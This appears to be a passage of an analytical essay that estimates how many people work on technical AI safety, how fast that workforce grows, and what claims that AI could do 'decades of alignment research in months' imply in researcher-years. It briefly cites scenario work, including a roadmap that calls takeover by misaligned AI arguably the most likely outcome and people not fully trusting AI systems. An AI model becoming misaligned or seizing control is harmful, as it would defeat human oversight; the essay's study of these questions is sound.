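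One of the two researchers then reviewed the papers on which the models disagreed. On centrality, the researcher agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. On screening, the researcher agreed with it in only 12 of 30, and in the other 18 it had kept papers that the researcher would have dropped. The later stage is meant to remove such papers. Because the check covered only disagreements, it could not find papers that both models got wrong.

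The definition of safety affects the count more than these errors do. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who had classified papers from many of the same conferences under a broader definition that includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro had classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

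### From papers to people

The ten conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers in 2025 by Silva and Oduro's definition. To turn that into a workforce, one would need to know how much work goes into a paper:

FTEs = papers per year × researcher-years per paper

Titles and abstracts don't show how much time each author spent on a paper, and the answer depends almost entirely on that. If a typical paper has five authors who each spend a month on it, 1,282 papers take about 530 researcher-years. The total rises to 1,282 if each author spends a fifth of a year, and to about 3,200 if each spends half a year. Any of these seems possible for some kind of paper, so choosing a value that gives 600 would not confirm McAleese's count.

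Counting distinct authors wouldn't solve the problem either. Someone who contributes one experiment to a safety paper and spends the rest of the year on translation software would count as much as someone who works on safety full-time.

Counting papers also misses a lot of the field. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, and much alignment research appears only as a preprint or a blog post. Organisations that evaluate models employ about a sixth of the people in McAleese's 2025 count, but dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and deception, and third-party auditing together account for only 38 conference papers in six years (less than 2% of the safety papers), compared with 761 for interpretability.

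Even so, the number of papers is some evidence that McAleese's count is too low. If the roughly 600 FTEs in his count had written all 1,282 papers, they would have averaged about two accepted conference papers each in a year, including those who run training programmes or test models for a government. More likely, many of the authors work at universities and companies outside his list, though some may spend only a small part of their time on safety.

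About a year and a half after his 2022 count, McAleese wrote in the forum discussion *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that the number of people working on safety in academia had probably grown faster than the number at new organisations, and that the true total could therefore be much higher than his model's estimate.

### "A few thousand people"

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 80,000 Hours, February 2026) gives a much larger figure of a few thousand people who focus their work on the most important risks from AGI.

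This covers much more than alignment. The risks that worry 80,000 Hours most include AI systems that pursue goals of their own, small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, the welfare of digital beings, and war between great powers. The count would presumably include a policy analyst who studies how to prevent an AI-assisted coup and a philosopher who works on whether AI systems can suffer, but neither would belong in a baseline for technical alignment research.

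Qureshi gives no calculation or breakdown for her figure. She compares it with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough for that comparison.

About 55% of the people in McAleese's 2025 total did technical work. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 4,000 and the technical share is the same, roughly 1,100 to 2,200 people do technical work. The lower figure is close to the top of the 900 to 1,200 range that one of McAleese's readers proposed. But the broader definition probably adds more policy people than engineers, in which case 55% is too high.

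Benjamin Todd makes a stronger claim about misalignment in particular. He told a reader of his newsletter that he was "pretty confident" thousands of people worked on it, not tens of thousands, judging from the organisations he knew. He was mainly ruling out a much larger field, and he didn't say how many of these people did research. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, but that they hadn't come out.

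No reliable count for 2026 had appeared by that spring. The September 2025 figure of 600 is still the most useful baseline because anyone can check it row by row, but nearly every other method suggests that the real number is higher. 6,000 researcher-years of AI work would equal ten years of work by a field of 600 people, or three years by a field of 2,000.

| Estimate | Date | What it counts | Method | Figure | Likely error |
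|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, earlier page | Before 19 December 2022 | Direct work on existential risk from AI | Rough calculation | 300, about 200 technical | Too low |
| McAleese | September 2022 | Technical AI safety FTEs | List of organisations | About 300 (99 to 558) | Too low |
| Hilton, AI Watch | January 2023 | Technical FTEs on existential risk | Staff in a database | 196 (76 to 536) | Probably too low |
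| Hilton, from Leech | January 2023 | The same, with a share of academia | Organisations plus an assumed academic share | 580 (125 to 1,848) | Could be either |
| Hilton, from McAleese | January 2023 | Technical FTEs on existential risk | Adjusted list of organisations | 267 (110 to 552) | Probably too low |
| Hilton, pooled | January 2023 | Technical and governance FTEs on existential risk | Geometric mean of his three estimates | About 400 (200 to 1,000), of which 312 technical | Probably too low |
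| McAleese | September 2025 | Technical AI safety FTEs | List of organisations | About 600 | Too low |
| McAleese | September 2025 | Technical and non-technical FTEs | List of organisations | About 1,100 | Probably too low, though some policy entries are too high |
| McAleese's reader | 2025 | Technical AI safety FTEs | Projection from past revisions | 900 to 1,200 | Could be either |
| Arb Research | December 2025 | FTEs on iterative alignment only | Judgement | More than 500 | Could be either |
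| Qureshi | February 2026 | People focused on major risks from AGI | Judgement | A few thousand | Too high as a count of technical researchers |
| Olson | March 2026 | People focused on making AI safe | Rough estimate of company staffing | One transatlantic flight | Too low for the whole field |
| Todd | Undated | People working on misalignment | Knowledge of the organisations | Thousands | Probably too high as a count of researchers |
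| Silva and Oduro | November 2026 | Safety papers at ten conferences in 2025 | Language-model classification | 1,282 papers | Not a headcount; misses work published elsewhere |

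## How fast the workforce is growing

The count of 600 dates from September 2025, and the field has kept hiring since. The headline figures for workforce growth range from 21% to 30% a year, while the number of safety papers at the big conferences has roughly doubled every year.

### Why the headcount rates differ

McAleese has published two growth rates for technical researchers. He got each by fitting an exponential curve, which rises by the same percentage every year, to estimates of how many people worked in the field in past years. The 2022 curve rises by 28% a year. The 2025 curve rises by 21%, and a similar curve for the number of organisations rises by 24%. His two headline counts, 300 and 600 three years apart, imply a rate in between:

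(600 / 300)^(1/3) ≈ 1.26, or 26% a year

The unrounded totals of 277 and 604 give annual growth of 30%. At 21% a year the field doubles in just over three and a half years, and at 30% in just over two and a half.

Part of the increase from 277 to 604 comes from wider coverage, since 143 of the 604 FTEs are at older groups missing from the 2022 table. If all 80 people in that table's "Other" row belonged to those groups, the 2022 count with the wider coverage would have been 340, and growth from there to 604 is 21% a year. If none did, it would have been 420. The 2025 total would then also need to include people outside the listed groups, and adding 80 for them brings it to 684, which makes growth 18% a year.

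Both rates are probably too low, because they are calculated as if the missed groups had as many staff in 2022 as in 2025. If those groups were half as big in 2022, the range is about 25% to 30%. So the two counts are compatible with growth rates from 18% to 30%, depending on how fast a few dozen small groups hired.

The 2022 curve projected 484 FTEs for 2025, a fifth below the 604 that McAleese later counted, mostly because the curve started too low. McAleese had fitted it to a table with only 237 people. Starting from 277 and adding 28% a year gives 581 for 2025, which is close to the actual count.

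His forecast for organisations was much less accurate. He expected the number to grow from about 20 to 40 by 2029, but the 2025 table already lists 66 active organisations. However, 39 of the groups in that table existed in 2022, so nearly half of the apparent growth predates his count. Growth from 39 to 66 is 19% a year.

### The flat-size assumption

The main flaw in the 21% figure is that McAleese's 2025 series counts each organisation at its present size in every year since it was founded. This inflates the early years but not the last one, which makes the growth rate too low.

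A hypothetical field has two organisations. One grew from one person in 2016 to ten in 2025, and the other started in 2024 with ten and still has ten. The field grew from one person to 20 in nine years, or about 39% a year. If we assume each organisation was always its 2025 size, the field appears to grow from ten people to 20, or only 8% a year.

For his 2022 curve, McAleese assumed that each organisation started with one person and added the same number of people every year. Applying that assumption to the 2025 table shows how much of the result depends on it.

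| Year | FTEs with flat sizes | FTEs with straight-line growth | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | At most 30, from a commenter's memory |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 | – |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 | 277, from McAleese's count that year |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | – |
| Yearly growth, 2016 to 2025 | 21% | 38% | – |

The straight-line rule fits 2015 better, but it gives far too few people for 2022, since McAleese had found 197 at named organisations alone. Many of the groups that began in 2021 and 2022 seem to have hired quickly and then slowed down, which neither rule allows for.

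Growing from 30 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 would mean 35% growth a year. That rate depends on one person's recollection, and a tiny field can grow that fast by adding a couple of groups a year. Growth since 2022 matters more for estimating the field's present size, so the range of 18% to 30% a year is the better guide.

The 2025 table also leaves out some closed organisations, an error in the other direction, because it makes the past workforce look smaller than it was and so raises the growth rate. The table lists only three groups that closed. It omits Encultured AI, which had two people in the 2022 table, and presumably others that nobody remembered to list. The effect is probably small next to that of the flat sizes, because most groups that closed and went unlisted had only a few staff.

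### Whether growth slowed in 2025

One reader of the 2025 count noticed that its last data points looked more like an S-curve than an exponential. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the table lacked organisations that would start later in the year.

The cut-off explains some of the flattening. The table has five groups that began in 2025, with 24 FTEs, compared with 15 groups and 83 FTEs for 2024. Scaling the 2025 figures up to twelve months gives about seven groups and 32 FTEs, still less than half the 2024 figures.

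The assumption that each group's size stays constant probably explains more, because it means the total can rise only when a new group appears. If Anthropic hired 20 safety researchers in 2025, the chart would show them arriving in 2021, when the company began. New groups also enter at the size they had in September 2025, so the most recent ones had little time to grow. The UK AI Security Institute, which started in 2023, had two years to reach 50 people, while a group that started in June 2025 had three months. Three groups with 25 FTEs between them also closed in 2024, roughly offsetting the 24 FTEs at the new groups.

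Very young groups are also harder to find, since they may not have a website yet. The flattening is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown. The chart can't show whether hiring slowed, because it puts every new hire at an old organisation in the wrong year.

### Why safety papers grew faster

The number of conference papers has grown at a very different rate. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, and found 34 safety papers at ten conferences in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The count slightly more than doubled each year on average, but it rose by about 68% a year up to 2023, more than tripled in 2024, and slightly more than doubled in 2025.

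The headcount grew more slowly than the number of papers, which rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025. McAleese counted 277 people in 2022, and the count for 2025 was 604. If the headcount had also grown eightfold, there would have been only about 75 people in 2023.

Growth in the conferences explains little of the rise in safety papers. The conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, an increase of 24% a year. If safety papers had kept their 2020 share of about 0.5%, there would have been roughly 100 of them in 2025, but their share rose to 6.4%.

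A more likely explanation is that most of the new papers come from people a list of safety organisations would miss. In a separate database of safety papers, known safety organisations or funders backed five of the nine papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 from 2026. The 2019 sample is very small, but by 2026 about five in six papers came from outside the dedicated field.

Many of these researchers may have changed subject without changing jobs. Under Silva and Oduro's definition, a university group that switched in 2023 from attacking narrow image classifiers to attacking language models would have gone from zero safety papers a year to several. Silva and Oduro also found that safety research shifted over time from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models, which fits this account. If these people now work mainly on safety problems, they belong in a broad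 count of the workforce, and the growth is real even without new hiring.

Paper counts may also have risen because each person wrote more papers, which would not be growth in the workforce. Research on computer science in general gives some reason to doubt that this explains much. According to *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026), earlier studies attribute much of the rise in paper counts to larger numbers of authors and to the way authors share credit. One of those studies found that early-career researchers' publication lists had grown longer, but their output stayed nearly stable once each paper's credit was divided among its authors. However, the data in these studies end before 2022, so they don't cover the period since language models became able to help write papers.

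Safety's share of AI papers is rising quickly, but its workforce may also be growing more slowly than the rest of AI. In the comments on the 2025 count, one reader guessed that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's 21% for safety. Ryan Kidd of MATS gives a higher figure in *AI safety undervalues founders*, writing that the leading AI companies had grown two- to threefold a year since 2022. Safety's share of conference papers probably overstates its position, because companies publish little of their most commercially valuable research.

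### New people and the shortage of supervisors

Many people want to join the field. According to an April 2026 estimate, research fellowships such as MATS were likely to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, three to four times the entire September 2025 workforce. If each fellow worked full-time for ten weeks, the length of the autumn programme that MATS (2026) advertised, they would do about 380 to 480 researcher-years of work in total. The real figure is lower if some fellowships are part-time.

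Counting fellows overstates the number of new people, because some do more than one fellowship. In a check of 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, 11% had gone on to do another. Graduates also add to the long-term workforce only if they stay in the field.

MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. The check of alumni from nine fellowships produced a similar number, but the person who did it worked quickly and judged by eye whether someone's job counted as safety. In a late 2025 survey of MATS alumni, between 83% and 100% of respondents from each recent cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, although the summary published with the results puts the share at "50–80%+" (MATS, 2026). Only 123 people answered, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to do so, so it treats the results as an upper bound.

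A retention rate of 80% can't easily apply to everyone who finished a fellowship in 2026, because it would mean at least 1,600 people starting or continuing in safety work in one year. A field of 600 FTEs adds 126 if it grows by 21%, and 180 if it grows by 30%. Either the field grew several times faster than before, or most of the graduates went to places that the 2025 count doesn't cover, or far fewer than 80% stayed. Lower retention seems likely to explain much of the gap, since the 80% figure comes mainly from a few selective programmes in years when fewer graduates were competing for jobs.

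According to Kidd's figures, applications to be MATS fellows were growing 80% a year and applications to be mentors 120%, but "deployed research talent" was growing only 25%. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25% a year, it would become about six times larger in that time.

The programmes have become much harder to get into as a result. Kidd wrote in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. MATS has since moved to three rounds a year to make more room.

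Organisations lack people to supervise newcomers. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that even where money was available, a senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before the quality of mentoring dropped. Organisations therefore hired mostly people who needed little supervision. They also relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because a bad hire would use up time they didn't have. Some large organisations had the capacity to grow but couldn't because of internal headcount limits.

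Research managers are also a substantial bottleneck, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), because people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. It adds that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, which suggests that the field could find some managers outside its pool of researchers.

Experienced people from other professions are applying, though often for posts outside research. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with 18 such professionals and seven people on the hiring side, mentions 670 applications for a single special-projects job. Yet posts stay empty for months, and some employers say they would rather leave one unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. With delays like that, a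 growing number of applicants is a poor guide to next year's headcount.

Hiring contractors doesn't solve the shortage of people to direct research either. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) estimated that 403 IT consultancies had about 1,100 machine learning researchers, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. They gave eight companies a three-day trial in making a model unlearn data in stages. Five earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical safety work, and three of those scored above 90%. But even the highly competent firms preferred someone else, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and direct the research.

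### What a new researcher adds

McAleese argued in 2022 that doubling the number of researchers would double the field's output, because it would double the number of highly productive people as well as unproductive ones. This holds if newcomers are as good as existing researchers and don't slow them down. Because supervisors are scarce, a new FTE probably contributes less than an average one, at least for the first year or two.

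An example with invented numbers shows how far growth in output could lag behind growth in headcount. A field of 600 researchers hires 126 more, an increase of 21%. In their first year, the new hires each do half as much as an average researcher, or 63 researcher-years in total. Each also takes up a tenth of a senior researcher's time, and a senior researcher produces twice the average, so supervision reduces output by about 25 researcher-years. The field's output rises by 38 researcher-years, or about 6%. Some of the gap closes later, as the new hires learn the work and start to supervise others.

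People disagree about whether new entrants are getting better or worse. One critic discussing Kidd's essay said that the median MATS participant had become weaker over several rounds, and that half of the participants couldn't explain at the end why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all improved. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth rounds guessed that quality had gone down slightly, but remembered more very incompetent people in the fourth. The critic and Kidd may both be right, since the critic cares most about understanding the problem and Kidd was citing mainly technical ability. Which matters more depends on whether the field needs people to run experiments or to decide which ones are worth running.

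The people MATS interviewed expected AI tools to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. They also found that senior engineers used AI agents much better than juniors, who often accepted bad code without noticing. If employers hire accordingly, headcount could grow more slowly while output per person rises, and FTE growth would become a worse guide to how much research the field does.

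### An extrapolation to December 2026

Extending the September 2025 count by 15 months at 21% a year gives

600 × 1.21^1.25 ≈ 760

That is about 750 FTEs in technical AI safety in December 2026, which is an extrapolation, not a count. Growth of 18% a year would give about 740, and 30% about 830, so over such a short period the growth rate matters less than errors in the original count. If the true figure for September 2025 was 900 to 1,200, as one of McAleese's readers suggested, the same 21% growth rate gives roughly 1,140 to 1,520.

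## What "decades of alignment research in months" can mean

Plans that rely on AI to do alignment research usually include a compression claim, which is a claim that AI will fit a long stretch of human research into a much shorter time. "Decades of research" could mean the work of one person, of today's field of about 600 people, or of a field that keeps growing. The largest of these is more than 6,000 times the smallest. Several of the best-known compression claims aren't about alignment.

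In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes whether people can automate alignment research safely from whether they can then do enough of it. Claims about doing decades of research in months concern the second question.

They also differ in whether they measure labour or results. Ten times as many researchers do ten times the labour, but they may produce much less than ten times as many useful findings.

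### Claims about alignment

The largest explicit figure for alignment comes from Jan Leike, who spoke in an interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), of automated researchers that could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". In July 2023 he co-led a new OpenAI team that wanted to work out, within four years, how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to train an AI system roughly as capable as a human alignment researcher and have it do most of the remaining work.

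Filan had asked how fast AI might improve once it helps to build its successors. Leike said he didn't know, but he pointed to game-playing systems such as AlphaGo that had got much better from week to week, and argued that people should plan for something similar. He thought the thousands of years would help alignment research keep up in that case, but he wasn't forecasting what OpenAI's system would deliver.

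His claim is about labour, since he compares the system's work with human work and doesn't say how much closer to a solution it would get. He also doesn't say whose years he means, but the simplest interpretation is years of one researcher's work. A thousand of those a week comes to 52,000 researcher-years a year, or 52,000 researcher-equivalents (each is enough AI labour to match one full-time human researcher). "Thousands" means at least twice that.

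If Leike meant years of the whole field's work, the number of researcher-equivalents is far higher. McAleese had counted about 300 people in 2022, so a thousand field-years a week would take nearly 16 million. This reading is possible, since Leike mentions "millions of virtual human equivalents" elsewhere in the interview. But he also talks about recruiting AI much as a team recruits people, which suggests he was counting in years of one person's work.

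*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional but detailed forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has two endings. In the Slowdown Ending, the leading company, OpenBrain, slows down, and AI systems do most of the thinking and all of the coding needed to make its next models safe. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* says the same work would take "many years for a group of hundreds of top human researchers".

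This claim is also about labour, and it gives a rough team size, which makes it easier to convert into researcher-years. Three hundred people working for ten years would do 3,000 researcher-years of work, or five years' work for a field of 600. But the wording is loose enough to cover anything from 200 people for five years (1,000 researcher-years) to 900 people for 15 years (13,500). Since the group consists of top researchers, matching their output would presumably take a larger number of average researchers.

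In July 2026 Kokotajlo's non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposes delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. A delay gives alignment researchers more calendar time, regardless of how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo argued in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that researchers won't get it on the current course.

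A supplement to AI 2040 covers a less favourable case, in which one responsible company leads its competitors by between one and twelve months. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* explains that the company would keep improving its models until they could automate both AI research and technical safety work, then pause and spend most of its lead on safety. The argument for waiting that long, that more capable models speed up safety work more, is qualitative. The roadmap uses a threefold acceleration of labour in AI research and development to mark roughly when AI becomes very useful for safety work, but that figure describes work on building AI, so it can't be used as an estimate of how much alignment research would speed up.

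How much the company would need to speed up research depends on the length of its lead. Fitting two decades of research into twelve months takes 20 times the normal pace, and fitting them into one month takes 240 times. The roadmap calls a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of the plan.

### Claims about AI progress and science

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues consider whether automated research could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which "years of advances are compressed into months or less". They mean advances in AI itself. They mention that AI could also speed up safety research, but the model behind their figures covers only the quality of AI software.

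They estimate that software improvements alone now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. With full automation and no other bottlenecks, each further doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI would be progressing more than ten times as fast as today. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

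Research reaches the tenfold pace only at the end of those 17 months. In the model, nine doublings take 17 months instead of the roughly 40 they would take at today's pace, so the average speed-up is about 2.4. A claim about the peak pace of research can therefore sound much like a claim about how much research will get done, even when the peak speed-up is about four times the average.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, estimated how much faster progress would be once AI systems had automated all the research at an AI company. His favourite calculation gave about 50 times the current pace, or a year of progress in a week. He thought that was probably too high and guessed about 20 times, maybe a bit lower. He found two or three times plausible if a shortage of computing power for experiments held the AI researchers back. He called the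 whole exercise "wild speculation".

Those speeds are for a single moment and measure algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more capability from the same computing power. Greenblatt's median for the whole first year was five or six orders of magnitude of such progress. He put the recent rate at perhaps four- or fivefold a year, so that much would normally take roughly seven to ten years. His median is closer to a decade of progress in a year than to decades in months.

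Greenblatt also distinguishes the amount of labour from the speed-up it produces. His 50-fold speed-up assumes AI labour equivalent to about a million leading researchers, thousands of times the labour he attributes to a company like OpenAI. *AI 2027* similarly uses a tenfold "progress multiplier", and both figures apply to algorithmic research.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the broadest claim. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to drive very rapid development, "compressing decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or months". The version they define most carefully is "a century in a decade", in which everything people would discover and invent by 2125, if progress continued at roughly the rate of the past hundred years, arrives within ten years. At that pace, starting from 1925, people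 would have landed on the moon by mid-1929.

This measures results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to vary by field. Subjects that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would speed up more than those that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. Alignment research is probably on the faster side, since most of it happens on computers. But some of it requires training large models, and a figure for science as a whole can't show how much that would slow alignment research down.

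| Claim | Subject | Measures | Size | If sustained for six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, in Filan | Alignment | Labour | At least 2,000 researcher-years a week | At least 52,000 researcher-years |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Alignment | Labour | Hundreds of top researchers for many years | – |
| *AI 2027*, progress multiplier | AI algorithms | Results | 10 times | 5 years of progress |
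| Chan and colleagues | AI progress | Results | 10 times, after about 17 months | 5 years of progress |
| Greenblatt, in 80,000 Hours | AI algorithms | Results | About 20 times (2 to 50) | 10 years of progress (1 to 25) |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Science and technology | Results | 10 times | 5 years of progress |

Two decades of progress in six months would be a 40-fold speedup. Of the claims about results, only the top of Greenblatt's range reaches 40, and he thinks that figure is too high. At a tenfold speedup, two decades of progress would take two years.

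### Two decades in six months, read four ways

Suppose someone claims that AI will do two decades of alignment research in six months. What that requires in labour follows from two formulas:

researcher-equivalents = researcher-years of work / years available

multiple of the field = researcher-equivalents / 600

The 600 is McAleese's count for September 2025, which is probably too low.

**Reading A: one researcher's two decades.** This is the smallest amount the words could mean.

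1 × 20 = 20 researcher-years

20 / 0.5 = 40 researcher-equivalents

Today's field does 20 researcher-years of work in about 12 days. The 40 FTEs McAleese counted at Anthropic would do it in six months without any automated researchers. (Forty people might still not achieve in six months what one person does in twenty years, because later ideas build on earlier ones.) If the claim means only that 20 researcher-years of work will be done in months, it gives little reason to expect the field to move faster.

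**Reading B: two decades of today's field.** Here the work is what 600 people would do if nobody joined or left for twenty years.

600 × 20 = 12,000 researcher-years

12,000 / 0.5 = 24,000 researcher-equivalents

24,000 / 600 = 40 times the field

At a thousand researcher-years a week, half of Leike's minimum, this would take 12 weeks. Human researchers would add little to the total, since 600 people contribute 300 researcher-years in six months.

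The figure also depends on the AI researchers doing the same mix of work as the field does now. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and hopes that a huge amount of it would help to automate the harder conceptual work safely. If the 12,000 researcher-years were all experiments, they'd amount to more than two decades of the field's experimental work and none of its conceptual work. Whether that counts as "two decades of alignment research" depends on how much the missing conceptual work matters.

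**Reading C: two decades of a growing field.** Without AI, the field presumably wouldn't stay at 600 people. If it grew 21% a year, the rate McAleese estimated, the work would add up like this:

600 × (1 + 1.21 + 1.21² + … + 1.21¹⁹) = 600 × (1.21²⁰ − 1) / 0.21 ≈ 126,000 researcher-years

126,000 / 0.5 ≈ 253,000 researcher-equivalents

253,000 / 600 ≈ 420 times the field

(The second line uses the unrounded total.) By the twentieth year the field would have about 22,000 people, and more than half of all the work would have been done in the last four years.

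The total over two decades depends heavily on the growth rate. At 18% a year it is about 88,000 researcher-years, or 290 times the field, and at 30% it is about 378,000, or 1,260 times. Nobody knows whether a small field can keep up any of these rates for that long. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, a little under 7% a year. At 7%, the alignment field would do about 25,000 researcher-years in two decades, twice as many as if it stayed the same size.

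**Reading D: the past two decades.** "Two decades of alignment research" could also mean the research people have already done. Running the 21% growth backwards from 600, with people joining throughout each year, gives

600 × (1 − 1.21⁻²⁰) / ln 1.21 ≈ 3,100 researcher-years

3,100 / 0.5 = 6,200 researcher-equivalents

6,200 / 600 ≈ 10 times the field

Here ln 1.21, about 0.19, is the growth rate for a field that hires continuously. Assuming continuous hiring for the growing field too would raise its total from 126,000 to about 139,000. The past two decades come to only about five field-years because the field was small for most of that time. At this growth rate, it would have had 13 people at the start of the two decades.

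Even 3,100 researcher-years may be too high, since the 21% growth curve probably overstates the field's size in the early years. A curve through the estimates of 30 people in 2015, 277 in 2022 and 604 in 2025 gives about 2,100 researcher-years, or seven times the field.

People have done very little work on some narrower subjects. Greenblatt guessed that they had spent about eight full-time years in total on models of how fast AI would improve once it automates AI research. AI equivalent to sixteen full-time researchers could match that in six months, so AI could do more research on a subject than people ever had without doing much work.

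| Reading | Researcher-years | Researcher-equivalents over six months | Multiple of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one researcher's two decades | 20 | 40 | 0.07 |
| B: two decades of today's field | 12,000 | 24,000 | 40 |
| C: two decades of a field growing 21% a year | 126,000 | 253,000 | 420 |
| D: the past two decades | 3,100 | 6,200 | 10 |

### Ratios and amounts of labour

The multiple of 40 for today's field doesn't depend on how many people the field has. If H is the headcount, it appears both in the work and in the comparison, so it cancels:

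(H × 20 / 0.5) / H = 40

If the field had 3,000 people, two decades of its work would be 60,000 researcher-years. Doing that work in six months would take 120,000 researcher-equivalents, which is still 40 times the size of the field. The multiple also doesn't depend on headcount when we count the work of a growing field or of the past two decades, as long as the growth rate stays the same. So the number of alignment researchers matters for working out how much AI labour is needed, but not for claiming a 40-fold speed-up.

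A claim that gives an amount of labour is different. For a thousand researcher-years a week,

1,000 × 52 / 600 ≈ 87 times the field

1,000 × 52 / 3,000 ≈ 17 times the field

The amount of AI labour is the same in both lines. It would be about 173 times the size of the field in 2022, when McAleese counted roughly 300 people, and about 69 times its size in December 2026, when his growth rate implies about 750.

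Leike made both kinds of claim in the same interview. Besides the thousands of years a week, he said that automating 99% or 99.9% of research tasks would give "10x, 100x, 1,000x as much research output". These are ratios, so converting them into researcher-years requires a team size. A team of 52 people with 1,000 times its normal output would do 52,000 researcher-years of work a year, or 1,000 a week. At the same ratio, all 600 people in today's field would do about 11,500 a week.

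The distinction also affects one of Leike's arguments for optimism. He pointed out that many more people work on making AI more capable than on aligning it. If automation helped both groups equally, he argued, alignment would gain much more because its community is smaller.

This is right if "equally" means the same amount of labour. Suppose alignment has 600 people, capabilities research has 5,400, and each gets 5,400 researcher-equivalents. Alignment's workforce then grows tenfold, while that of capabilities research only doubles. But if automation multiplies each group's output by ten, capabilities research stays nine times as large as alignment. The second case seems more likely if both groups use the same tools in the same way. The first would require a company to give alignment as many AI researchers as it gives capabilities research.

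### Which reading fits each claim

Leike's context best supports measuring the work in researcher-years, as reading A does, but in amounts thousands of times larger. Even his minimum of 2,000 researcher-years a week comes to 52,000 in six months. That is more than four times what a field of today's size would do in two decades, and about two-fifths of what a field growing 21% a year would do in the same period.

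The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is closest to reading B because it describes a group of fixed size, perhaps about as large as today's field, working for many years. The number of field-years this represents depends on what the two vague words mean.

None of the four readings directly matches the claims about results, because all four measure labour, and more labour may not bring proportionally more progress. The closest reading is probably the growing field. Greenblatt compares future progress with today's pace, as do Chan and colleagues, who also cite evidence that in areas such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up a steady pace has required more and more researchers. If alignment is similar, two decades of progress at today's pace would take more labour than today's workforce would supply in two decades, though the difference is small for a single year.

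MacAskill and Moorhouse use the past century as their comparison, when research effort was also growing. They say it is now growing by less than 5% a year worldwide. If it grew by 5% a year, the next hundred years would contain about 2,600 years of effort at today's level. Fitting that much labour into a decade would take 260 times today's research workforce, even though the claim is only that results would come about ten times faster.

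For alignment, the right reading depends on what the compressed research is supposed to replace. Someone who says only that AI will do "decades of alignment research", without mentioning growth, most naturally means decades of work by a field of today's size. The sensible default for two decades in six months is therefore 40 times the field's current pace. Someone who argues that a delay is unnecessary because AI can make up for the lost time should count the work of a growing field, since people would keep joining during a delay. If the field grew 21% a year from September 2025, it would do about 38,000 researcher-years of work by September 2039, just before the date in AI 2040. That is more than three times what a field of today's size would do in two decades, without counting any help from AI.

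Any of the larger readings would also leave people very little time to follow the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to people being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advances at its usual speed. At a fortyfold acceleration, they would be awake for 25 minutes. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people still read the experiment reports and argue about them because they don't fully trust the AI systems. If all 600 people in today's field did only that, each would have to keep up with the output of 40 researchers at the fortyfold rate.

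## How much faster many AI researchers would make the work

Matching two decades of work by today's field in six months would take 24,000 researcher-equivalents, or 40 times the field's current size. A large AI company could probably run many more than that once its systems can do research as well as experts, but the added researchers may not make progress 40 times faster.

### How many AI researchers one company could run

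To estimate the size of a possible AI workforce, Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens a company's computers can generate in a day by the number that a day's research takes. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI alone could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day with the computing power it has for running its models rather than training them. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as one researcher's working day.

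10¹³ / 500,000 = 20 million researcher-equivalents

They assume the true number of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times lower or higher, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

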